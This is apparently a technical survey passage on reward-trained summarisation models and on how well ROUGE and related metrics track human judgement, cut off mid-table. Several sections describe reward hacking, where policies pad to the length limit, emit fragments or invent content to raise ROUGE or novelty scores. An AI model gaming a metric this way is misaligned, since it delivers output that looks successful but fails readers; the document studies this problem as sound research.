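In MIXER, Ranzato and colleagues' gradual move from cross-entropy to reward, the reward takes over from the end of the text backwards. In their summarisation experiment, the policy reads the first sentence of a news article and writes a headline of up to 15 words. Training goes as follows:

1. Train on the reference headlines with the cross-entropy loss for 20 passes over the data.
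2. For the next five passes, use cross-entropy for all but the last two words. The policy writes those two itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the ROUGE-2 of the whole headline.
3. Every five passes, hand over two more words, until the policy writes the entire headline and only the reward trains it.

At each stage the policy has to continue from a beginning that it already handles well.

On headlines, MIXER's gain in ROUGE-2, from 13.01 to 16.22, seems to depend on scoring the whole text, not just on practice with the model's own words. Ranzato and colleagues checked this by testing a method that feeds the model some of its own words but keeps the reference as the target, and it scored only 12.18. In translation, however, the same method brought most of MIXER's gain.

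Nobody rated the headlines for quality, and the published examples are mixed. One article reports that Greece risks bankruptcy if it does not take radical measures to fix its finances. The supervised model's headline is barely intelligible. MIXER's headline begins "greece does not take radical measures", which is better English but turns a warning into a statement of fact.

### Self-critical training

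Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced MIXER's learned prediction with the self-critical baseline, which is the score of the model's own greedy output (its most probable word at each step). Their captioning system also used greedy output after training, so a sample becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the system's current output. On image captions, their method slightly outscored MIXER, 106.3 to 104.9 on CIDEr, another overlap score.

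Paulus and colleagues applied it to summaries. For each article $x$ the policy writes a sampled summary $y^s$ and a greedy summary $\hat{y}$. With ROUGE-L as the reward $r$, the loss is

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the reference is again "police arrested two men" and the greedy output is "police arrested three men", which has a ROUGE-L of 0.75. The policy might then draw any of these samples:

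| Sample | ROUGE-L | Sample minus greedy | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| "police arrested two men today" | 0.89 | +0.14 | More probable |
| "police arrested two" | 0.86 | +0.11 | More probable |
| "officers detained a pair of men" | 0.20 | −0.55 | Less probable |

If the first sample has a log-probability of −4, its loss is −0.14 × −4, or 0.56. Raising the log-probability to −3 lowers the loss to 0.42, so training makes the sample more probable. For the third sample the sign is reversed, and training makes a true paraphrase less probable because it scored worse than a false sentence. The second sample stops before the noun but still becomes more probable, because all three of its words match.

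A single greedy output gives only a rough estimate of the policy's average score. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) sampled five captions per image and compared each caption's score with the mean score of the other four. This made the gradient less noisy and raised CIDEr from 126.6 to 129.6 on the strongest of four models. GRPO, which is common in later work on language models, also compares each sample's score with a group mean.

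### Why a weight of 0.9984 still leaves room for the reference

To protect fluency, Paulus and colleagues also tried a mixture of the reward loss and the ordinary supervised loss $L_{ml}$:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The supervised loss still matters at a weight of only 0.0016 because the two losses work on different scales. Supervised training raises the probability of every word in the reference at every step. Reward training multiplies its updates by a difference in ROUGE, which is often small and changes sign from sample to sample, so many of the updates cancel out. It also can't directly raise a word's probability until the policy samples that word.

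Suppose the right next word currently has a probability of 0.01, and choosing it would put the final ROUGE-L 0.1 above average. The policy draws this word about once in a hundred times, so the average push from the ROUGE reward on the word's score (the number that the network converts into a probability) is 0.9984 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0010. The push from the supervised loss is 0.0016 × 0.99, or about 0.0016. The supervised loss can therefore have a larger effect than the reward on unlikely words, despite its small weight.

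### The best ROUGE score and the least readable summaries

Paulus and colleagues trained three versions of the same network on CNN/DailyMail. One was supervised, and the other two started from it and were trained further with a reward. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. The workers could see the article but did not know which system had produced each summary.

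| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the lowest ratings from readers. Their relevance ratings fell too, although ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a summary has the right content. Irritation with the bad writing may explain some of that drop, since the same people rated both the writing and the relevance.

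The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and higher-quality summaries according to human evaluation, but these results come from two different versions of the model. People found the version that scored 41.16 the least readable. They gave the best marks to the mixed version, which scored 39.87.

One article shows how the ROUGE scores and the human marks differed. It reports that the racing driver Jenson Button missed his 100th race for McLaren because of a technical fault, while Lewis Hamilton continued to do better than his team-mate Nico Rosberg. The reward-only summary opens with two good sentences, but then continues: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." The rest consists of fragments such as "In 11 races" and "To lead 2,000 laps", some stray full stops, and finally the word "And". Its ROUGE-1 score is 50.00, compared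 with 41.58 for the supervised summary and 44.00 for the mixed one.

The fragments score well because the reference says that Hamilton "has out-qualified and finished ahead of" Rosberg at every race this season. Nine of the 17 words in that sentence also appear in the fragments in the same order. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so all nine count, even though the fragments attribute Hamilton's results to a man who never started the race.

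The other two summaries of this article are mostly grammatical, but they are inaccurate too. The supervised version includes an invented trip to Azerbaijan for Button, and the mixed version describes him as someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". The workers did not rate accuracy separately, so the mixed version's better ratings don't show that it contained fewer false statements.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the length limit and often stopped in mid-sentence. They give no reason for this, but if the reward was F1, as in their evaluation, the formula suggests one. With $m$ matches, $c$ sequences in the candidate and $r$ in the reference, F1 equals $2m/(c+r)$. Adding $k$ more sequences, of which $j$ match, raises F1 whenever

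$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

A typical ROUGE-2 score on this dataset is 0.16, so extra text raises the score if more than 8% of its word pairs, or about one in twelve, match the reference. For ROUGE-L, which is typically around 0.37, the threshold is over 18%. Padding is therefore easier to justify under ROUGE-2, and where the text breaks off hardly affects the score.

Gehrmann calls such results reward hacking, in which a model produces text that is not fluent but earns a high reward. These results are also an early case of over-optimisation, which later researchers measured systematically. Besides mixing in the supervised loss, researchers tried adding terms to the reward and changing how the reward updates the policy. Others kept the mixed loss but replaced ROUGE with a score based on word embeddings.

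### A reward for new phrases

Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, wanted to reduce copying. They built on Paulus and colleagues' network and added a language model trained on the reference summaries, to help with phrasing. They also added a second reward for novelty, the share of the summary's three-word sequences that do not occur in the article:

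$$R_{nov} = \frac{\text{three-word sequences not in the article}}{\text{three-word sequences in the summary}} \times \frac{\text{length of summary}}{\text{length of reference}}$$

The length ratio prevents the policy from earning a high score with a very short summary. The full reward is 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times novelty, and the policy trains on it with the same mixed loss and the same $\gamma$. On the validation articles, the versions with the added language model compare as follows:

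| Training | ROUGE-1 | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.43 | 26.1% |
| Mixed, ROUGE reward | 41.06 | 19.8% |
| Mixed, ROUGE and novelty reward | 40.72 | 37.3% |

Training on ROUGE alone made the policy copy more. Adding the novelty reward more than reversed this and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.3 points, though human-written summaries are still far more novel, at about 72%.

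A summary can score high on novelty without being good. If an article reports that police arrested two men, the incorrect summary "police arrested three men" gets the maximum novelty score, because neither of its three-word sequences occurs in the article. Kryściński and colleagues show that inserting random words into the supervised model's output also raises its novelty score, although it lowers the ROUGE score.

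Readers did not prefer the more novel summaries. On 100 test articles, with five raters each, the full system scored 6.35 for readability and 6.63 for relevance. The pointer-generator, which copies far more, scored 6.76 and 6.73. The 95% margins were just under 0.2, so the two systems are about equal on relevance and the full system is probably somewhat less readable. The raters did not see a version without the novelty reward, so it is unclear whether the reward or the language model was responsible.

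These margins also help interpret Paulus and colleagues' study, which had the same number of articles and raters but no published margins. If its ratings were about as noisy, the 2.6-point fall in readability is far too large to be chance. The mixed version's advantage of about 0.3 over supervised training is much less certain.

### Changing the update

In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) kept ROUGE-L as the reward but used it differently to update the policy. They started from PEGASUS, a large pre-trained summarisation model, and tested two kinds of update on nine datasets.

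One of them modifies self-critical training so that samples worse than the greedy output are ignored. The weight of a sample becomes

$$\max\big(0,\; r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)$$

In the police example, the true paraphrase would keep its probability, while "police arrested two" would still gain.

The other update, RISK, compares two or three candidate summaries with each other. Let $q(y)$ be the share of probability that candidate $y$ has within this small set $U$, after an adjustment for length. The loss is

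$$L_{RISK} = -\sum_{y \in U} r(y)\, q(y)$$

The candidates' shares add up to 1, so one share can grow only if the others' total shrinks. Training shifts probability towards candidates with higher ROUGE.

With all the training data, both updates raised ROUGE-1 on most datasets, but usually not by much. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.58 to at most 40.88, while ROUGE-2 fell slightly. The gain was larger on a collection of US Congress bills, from 52.98 to 54.30. No method was best on every dataset. The evaluation used only automatic scores, so it can't show whether readers would notice any improvement.

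Parnell and colleagues also build their candidates in an unusual way. The model predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference, not from its own earlier predictions. Because no prediction depends on the ones before it, training on these candidates does not teach the policy to continue its own text.

Parnell and colleagues' preliminary tests show how much such a system depends on the supervised loss. They combined this loss with standard REINFORCE in different proportions and trained on all of CNN/DailyMail. ROUGE-1 on the validation articles was 35.6 with a supervised weight of 0.9, 24.4 with 0.5 and 3.5 with 0.1. Giving the reward more weight thus lowered the score it was meant to raise, whereas Paulus and colleagues' reward-only model failed in a different way but did achieve the high ROUGE it was trained for. The candidates may be part of the cause, because a string of guesses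 can score well even when the model can no longer write a summary unaided.

### Does the reward steer the policy at all?

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that improvements from this kind of training may have little to do with the reward.

Suppose a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the least likely one is best. Plain REINFORCE draws the best word only one time in ten. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever word was drawn, so most updates favour the most likely word. The best word gets larger updates, but its probability may take a long time to catch up. Meanwhile, the word that was already most likely becomes even more likely, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect.

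They simulated this with a vocabulary of about 31,000 tokens. The correct word received a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words received 1, and all others received 0. After 100,000 updates, the correct word had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. In their real translation system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

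They then trained the translation system with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation the same reward of 1, it rose to 30.72.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison and could not reproduce the gain from a constant reward. When they continued training on the data the model had already learned from, no method gained much, which they suggest could explain why a constant reward had seemed to do as well as a real one. They also moved a trained model to a new kind of text, where it had more to learn:

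| Reward on the new kind of text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus its running average | 24.53 |
| Several samples compared with each other | 27.08 |

Here the reward clearly mattered, and it helped most when the update could also make poor samples less probable.

The strong form of Choshen and colleagues' argument fits summarisation poorly. In self-critical training, a constant reward would give the sampled and greedy summaries the same score. The difference between the scores would be zero and the policy would not change, so a constant reward can't explain the gains in ROUGE. Different rewards also led to different behaviour. The ROUGE-2 reward produced summaries that ran to the length limit, and the novelty reward nearly doubled the share of new phrases. The supervised model's existing preferences don't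 easily explain the fragments about Jenson Button, since its own summary of the article consists mostly of complete sentences.

The part of the argument about exploration applies better to summarisation. A summarisation policy also learns only from the summaries it samples, and supervised training has made most alternatives very unlikely. If a good paraphrase starts with a tiny probability, the policy may never sample it, and if it does, the ROUGE reward could make the paraphrase even less likely.

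## How well ROUGE and similar scores agree with human judgement

Training on ROUGE makes sense only if people usually prefer the higher-scoring summary. To check this, researchers ask people to rate a set of summaries, then compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The result depends heavily on whether they compare whole systems or single summaries.

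### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

For a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's scores and human ratings over many documents and compare the averages. For a summary-level correlation, they compare the scores and ratings of individual summaries. A score can correlate strongly with human ratings at the system level but weakly at the summary level, as in this invented example with three systems and five documents. Each cell gives a human rating out of 5, then a ROUGE-1 score.

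| Document | System A | System B | System C | Highest rating | Highest ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 38 | 4 / 42 | 2 / 30 | A | B |
| 2 | 5 / 36 | 3 / 34 | 4 / 40 | A | C |
| 3 | 4 / 52 | 5 / 40 | 1 / 31 | B | A |
| 4 | 3 / 50 | 4 / 39 | 2 / 33 | B | A |
| 5 | 5 / 44 | 2 / 40 | 3 / 31 | A | A |
| Mean | 4.4 / 44 | 3.6 / 39 | 2.4 / 33 | A | A |

The averages put the systems in the right order, but on four of the five documents the summary with the highest ROUGE-1 is not the one with the highest rating. Using ROUGE-1 to pick a summary for each document would give an average rating of 4.0, which is worse than using system A every time.

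Averaging scores over many documents largely cancels errors that vary from one document to the next. Over the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles, a typical error of 10 points on a single summary shrinks to about 0.1 in the average. Averaging does not remove errors that recur on every document, such as a bonus for longer summaries.

Training depends on the scores of individual summaries. Self-critical training, for example, compares a sampled summary with the greedy one. Both come from the same policy, so they are usually closer in quality than the outputs of two different systems, and after supervised training few of the policy's summaries are terrible. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) therefore argue in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that an evaluation score should rank summaries of every quality level, while a reward mainly has to separate the best from the mediocre and the bad.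 In the invented example, ROUGE-1 puts two of every three pairs in the right order on every document, but on the first four it scores the second-best summary above the best, so training on it would push the policy towards the second-best.

### Ratings of 2,500 news summaries

To measure the summary-level correlation, Böhm and colleagues used ratings that Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had collected for *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. The ratings cover 500 CNN/DailyMail articles with five summaries each: the reference and the outputs of four systems, two from See and colleagues and two from Paulus and colleagues. Crowd workers rated each summary's fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale, which Böhm and colleagues express as −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues report five raters per summary, although Chaganty and colleagues mention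 two or three.

Böhm and colleagues call a summary good if its average overall rating is at least 0.5 and it ranks among the top two of the five for its article. In the table, a score's precision is the share of the summaries it picks out that are good, and its recall is the share of the good summaries that it picks out.

| Score | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Precision | Recall |
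|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 39.2% | 42.8% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.259 | 0.278 | 40.8% | 44.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.274 | 0.297 | 39.0% | 42.6% |
| METEOR | 0.305 | 0.285 | 40.9% | 44.4% |
| BERT embeddings | 0.312 | 0.335 | 44.0% | 48.4% |
| InferSent embeddings | 0.329 | 0.339 | 41.7% | 46.0% |

Spearman's correlation compares rank orders and Pearson's compares the values themselves. The last two scores use a pre-trained network to turn the summary and the reference into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are.

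More than half of the summaries each score picks are not good by this definition. Choosing two of the five summaries at random would find 40% of the good ones, so if ROUGE-1 picks two per article, its recall of 42.8% is barely better than chance. Böhm and colleagues also found that summaries with the top rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings.

However, the raters saw the summary without the article. Chaganty and colleagues designed the study to measure the quality of the language and left the choice of content to later work, so a fluent summary that missed the point of the article could get full marks. Since ROUGE is meant to measure content, some of the disagreement arises because the raters were judging language rather than content.

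In a separate test on question answering, Chaganty and colleagues also had people judge content. ROUGE-L ranked whole systems well, but within one system its correlation with correctness was only 0.31. Of 304 answers with a ROUGE-L above 0.5, 285 were correct, so a high score reliably indicated a correct answer. A low score was weak evidence of an error, because 815 of the 1,100 correct answers scored below 0.5. One of them defined onomatopoeia as naming a thing by imitating its sound, but scored only 0.23 because the reference used different words.

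### How much noise in the ratings matters

Raters disagree with each other, so even a perfect score would not correlate perfectly with their ratings. The standard correction for this effect, called attenuation, is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_a^2 / k}}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance in true quality between summaries. A summary's true quality is the average rating that an unlimited number of raters would give it. $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance between ratings of the same summary, and $k$ is the number of raters. For overall quality, Chaganty and colleagues estimate both variances at 0.28. With five raters the square root is √(0.28/0.336), or 0.91, and with three it is 0.87.

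Because the human ratings are noisy, even a perfect score would have a correlation of about 0.9 with them. Correcting for this noise, with five raters, raises ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation only from 0.30 to 0.33, so noise explains little of the shortfall. A reward that Böhm and colleagues trained on part of the ratings reached a Spearman correlation of 0.505 on the rest, which confirms that much more of the variation can be predicted than ROUGE-1 captures.

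Noise matters more when the summaries are close in quality, as samples from the same policy often are. If the spread in true quality were half as wide, $\sigma_f^2$ would fall to 0.07 and the cap with five raters would fall to 0.75.

### One reference, longer summaries and an unreachable maximum

The reference summary for each CNN/DailyMail article would have been different if someone else had written it. *References Matter* (2025) measured how much this affects ROUGE scores, using 100 articles with eleven human-written summaries each. The human summaries averaged only 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L when each was scored against the other ten. On ROUGE-1, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 points apart on average, while the outputs of all the tested systems spanned less than 20 points.

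They then ranked 20 systems using one randomly chosen reference per article and repeated this 100 times. On average, two such ROUGE-1 rankings put about one in four pairs of systems in a different order. With METEOR, the figure was about one in eight.

Length also affects the score. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (2019) showed, according to Böhm and colleagues, that between 50 and 110 tokens, longer summaries get a higher ROUGE F1. Böhm and colleagues use this to explain a result of their own. They had five people rate the summaries that two systems produced for 30 articles. The systems were REFRESH and Chen and Bansal's extractor without its rewriter. The extractor's summaries averaged 94.5 tokens and REFRESH's averaged 83.4. The extractor scored higher on ROUGE-1, 41.5 to 40.0, but its average rating was 1.66 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for REFRESH. Four of the extractor's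 30 summaries also contained repeated sentences, which readers disliked.

The maximum ROUGE score is not always attainable. In *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* (2017), Schluter argued that even human writers cannot produce optimal summaries by this measure. This can happen when scores are averaged over several references. Suppose the references are "police arrested two men" and "officers detained two men". Copying either gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1 against one and 0.5 against the other, an average of 0.75. The jumble "police officers arrested detained two men" scores 0.80 against both, which is higher than the average for either proper sentence, and no text can average 1. Extractive policies face a further limit because the reference is rarely a set of sentences from the article. Even the best extract for the Chikungunya story scored only 59.3 out of 100.

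### SummEval: expert ratings of whole systems

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected ratings for 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five crowd workers and three experts, who had all written about summarisation, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with the article in front of them:

- Coherence: the sentences build on each other and form a whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement.
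- Fluency: the individual sentences are well formed.
- Relevance: the summary contains the important information and little else.

The crowd's and the experts' ratings had a correlation close to zero. For example, one summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The experts did not agree well with each other at first either. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 only after a second round in which they reviewed their disagreements and could see each other's scores. Whether a score agrees with human judgement therefore depends partly on who the judges are, and the ratings that Böhm and colleagues used came from a crowd.

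Fabbri and colleagues compared the automatic scores with the experts' ratings at system level, using eleven references per article. They report Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order under both measures minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 0.25 means that 62.5% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% from guessing.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
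|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| CHRF (shared character sequences) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Even with eleven reference summaries, ROUGE-1 ranks about three in ten pairs of systems differently from human judges on relevance, the quality where it agrees with them best. ROUGE-L, which Paulus et al. and Kryściński et al. used as their reward, agrees with human judgement less than the other two ROUGE scores on every quality.

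The higher figures for consistency may come from copying. The measure in the last row is the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. It needs no reference summary, but it predicts consistency better than any of the three ROUGE scores in the table. Copied statements are usually true, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest that ROUGE does well here because most of these systems copied heavily. If so, the correlation between ROUGE and consistency would be weaker for policies that copy less.

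The ratings also allow a comparison of several systems from the previous two sections:

| System | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 39.9 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| RNES (ROUGE and coherence reward) | 40.9 | 3.71 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.06 |
| BanditSum (ROUGE reward) | 41.4 | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Pointer-generator (supervised) | 39.2 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
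| Chen and Bansal (ROUGE reward) | 40.6 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Kryściński and colleagues (ROUGE and novelty reward) | 39.9 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

Lead-3 and the system with the novelty reward have the same ROUGE-1, but lead-3 has the highest ratings in the table for coherence, fluency and relevance, and the novelty system has the lowest. The novelty system's consistency rating of 3.27 is also far below the rest, probably because many of its new phrases contained information that was not in the article. BanditSum has the highest ROUGE-1, but the experts found RNES more coherent and more relevant. This fits Wu and Hu's finding that adding coherence to the reward helps readers while slightly lowering ROUGE, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

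### Two summaries from the same model

Stiennon and colleagues made the comparison closest to what happens in training. They took pairs of summaries written by the same model for the same document and measured how often various scores picked the one a rater preferred, which guessing would do half the time.

| Source of both summaries | A second rater | ROUGE | Choosing the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
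| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters, TL;DR | 68.6% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion, TL;DR | 70.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Model trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion, TL;DR | 60.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion, CNN/DailyMail | 66.9% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on Reddit summaries from the supervised models, but only 50% of the time on summaries from the model trained on human feedback. On news, choosing the longer summary matched raters' choices more often than ROUGE did.

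Some of the fall could be because the better model's summaries were harder to tell apart, since agreement between raters also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4% (with a standard error of about 6 points). A simple model can separate this effect from a decline in ROUGE itself. Suppose that each rater independently picks the truly better summary with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so agreement of 70.8% implies a $p$ of 0.82, and 60.4% implies 0.73. A perfect score would agree with a rater at those rates, which are 32 and 23 points above chance. ROUGE was 7 points above chance on the supervised model's summaries and no better than chance on the better model's.

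The raters' choices were still partly predictable. Raters preferred the longer summary 55.8% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched their choices on 62% of pairs. ROUGE probably failed because raters by then preferred the model's summaries to the references, so similarity to a reference no longer indicated quality.

### Summaries by current language models

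*References Matter* also includes new ratings of four language models from 2024. Each model wrote one-sentence summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated these along with five human summaries of each document, and chose the best and worst of the nine.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Relevance (out of 5) | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst |
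|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 45.0 | 18.7 | 34.5 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.0 | 19.2 | 34.2 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 3B | 43.5 | 20.0 | 35.3 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 19.1 | 34.2 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% |

GPT-4o has the highest ROUGE-1 score but the lowest relevance rating. Llama has the highest ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores, but the students chose its summaries as the worst most often. Claude has the best ratings and the lowest ROUGE-2 score. These comparisons cover only four models with small differences in relevance, so they do not establish a system-level correlation, and the researchers did not compute one. At summary level, they found weak correlations or none, lower than for the older systems in SummEval.

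The students rated most of the models' summaries slightly above the human ones, which would make the references a poor target. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found the opposite for five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five datasets, which included scientific articles and European law, raters ranked the human reference above each model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases. The raters found the references more informative and more faithful, but less coherent than the summaries by GPT and Claude. So whether a reference is a good target depends on the dataset. Even a good reference may be a poor basis for counting shared words, because the human writers in this study used a more varied vocabulary and reordered the content more than the models did. A model's summary could therefore include the same information as the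 reference but share few words with it.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 automatic scores with seven sets of human ratings. On SummEval's news summaries, ROUGE-L had a Kendall's tau of 0.55 with human ratings. Overlap scores did much worse on long documents, and for research papers BLEU had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy. On patents, three models that copied long passages scored high on ROUGE, but raters found their summaries unclear. Most of the rated summaries come from systems older than today's language models. The paper describes its evaluation as reference-free, so its overlap scores may compare a summary with the source document instead of a reference summary.

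For the same SummEval ratings, Fabbri and colleagues report no figure above 0.26 for ROUGE-L. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes that results often conflict across validation studies, which differ in their tasks, correlation measures and quality of human ratings. No study here settles whether reference-based scores can rank current models, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on them for that purpose.

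### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE's greatest advantage is its low cost. BanditSum goes through about 287,000 articles three times and scores 20 extracts per article each time, for a total of about 17 million scores. At the 15 cents per summary that Chaganty and colleagues paid, human ratings would have cost about $2.6 million. ROUGE is also easy to adapt to other languages and gives the same result whenever researchers use the same settings. In the survey for *References Matter*, 79% of summarisation papers from three conference series in 2023 and 2024 used ROUGE.

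ROUGE has a better record at system level than the recent figures suggest. It ranked systems reliably in the summarisation contests of the 2000s, for which Lin designed it. Those systems were weaker than current ones, and clear differences in quality are easier to detect. According to Fabbri and colleagues, Peyrard found in 2019 that standard scores largely agree with each other about summaries of that quality but disagree about better ones.

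*References Matter* also found that summary-level correlations with human judgement on SummEval rose steadily with the number of references, though the language models' summaries showed no such gain. If each summary's score is its highest against any reference, ROUGE needs five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, does with one.

ROUGE can't replace many human ratings. Chaganty and colleagues worked out the best unbiased way to combine a few human ratings with automatic scores for every summary. With existing scores, this method reduced the number of human ratings needed by only 7% to 13%.

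Training on a score can still improve summaries when its summary-level correlation with human judgement is only 0.3. If true quality and score both follow bell curves, choosing the highest-scoring of several samples brings 30% of the improvement that a perfect score would bring. Random errors also average out over many updates, much as they do over many documents. But padding, copying and well-placed fragments raise the score systematically, so the errors they cause do not average out. Once a policy has learned these habits, its summaries also no longer resemble the ones on which researchers measured the correlation.

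## Rewards that compare meaning with the reference

ROUGE does not count synonyms as matches, so training a policy on it does little to encourage paraphrasing. In 2019 researchers began to replace the count of shared words with learned measures of similarity, some of them later fitted to human ratings. These measures still compare the summary with the reference, so comparing them with ROUGE as rewards helps to show whether ROUGE's faults come from exact word matching or from the reference itself.

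### Matching words by their vectors

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) bases its score on BERT, a network pre-trained to fill in missing words. BERT turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". The cosine similarity of two words measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

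BERTScore matches every word to the most similar word in the other text. Let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be the vectors of the $m$ reference words and $\mathbf{v}_j$ those of the $k$ candidate words, all scaled to length 1 so that a product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \max_{j}\, \mathbf{u}_i^\top \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j} \max_{i}\, \mathbf{u}_i^\top \mathbf{v}_j$$

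F1 combines the two as it does for ROUGE. Take the reference "two men arrested" and the candidate "two suspects detained", with invented similarities:

| Reference word | "two" | "suspects" | "detained" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "two" | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| "men" | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| "arrested" | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best match | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.90 | |

Recall is the mean of the last column, 0.84, and precision is the mean of the bottom row, 0.86, so F1 is 0.85. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, even if that word is already paired. "Men" is closest to "suspects", but "suspects" is closest to "arrested". ROUGE-1 would give this candidate only 0.33.

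A wrong number is harder to detect. BERT learns from the contexts in which words occur, and "two" and "three" occur in nearly the same contexts, as do the names of different cities, so their vectors are probably close. If "three" had a similarity of 0.85 to "two" and the other words matched at 0.97, the false candidate "three men arrested" would have a BERTScore of 0.93. It would still score higher than the true paraphrase, though by 0.08 instead of the 0.33 under ROUGE-1.

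Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gain on paraphrases with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning. Their closest test of wrong facts uses sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". A score should rank true paraphrases above pairs like this one. BERTScore did so 69% of the time, compared with 54% for ROUGE-L and 50% for guessing. A BERT classifier trained on such swaps reached 83%, so some of the weakness probably comes from comparing words one at a time, not from BERT itself.

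### BERTScore as the reward for summaries

Li, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, put BERTScore F1 into self-critical training in place of ROUGE-L. They trained the same network with several rewards, with and without the supervised loss that Paulus and colleagues had mixed in. On CNN/DailyMail the results were:

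| Training | BERTScore F1 | ROUGE-L | Repeated five-word sequences | Five-word sequences not in the article |
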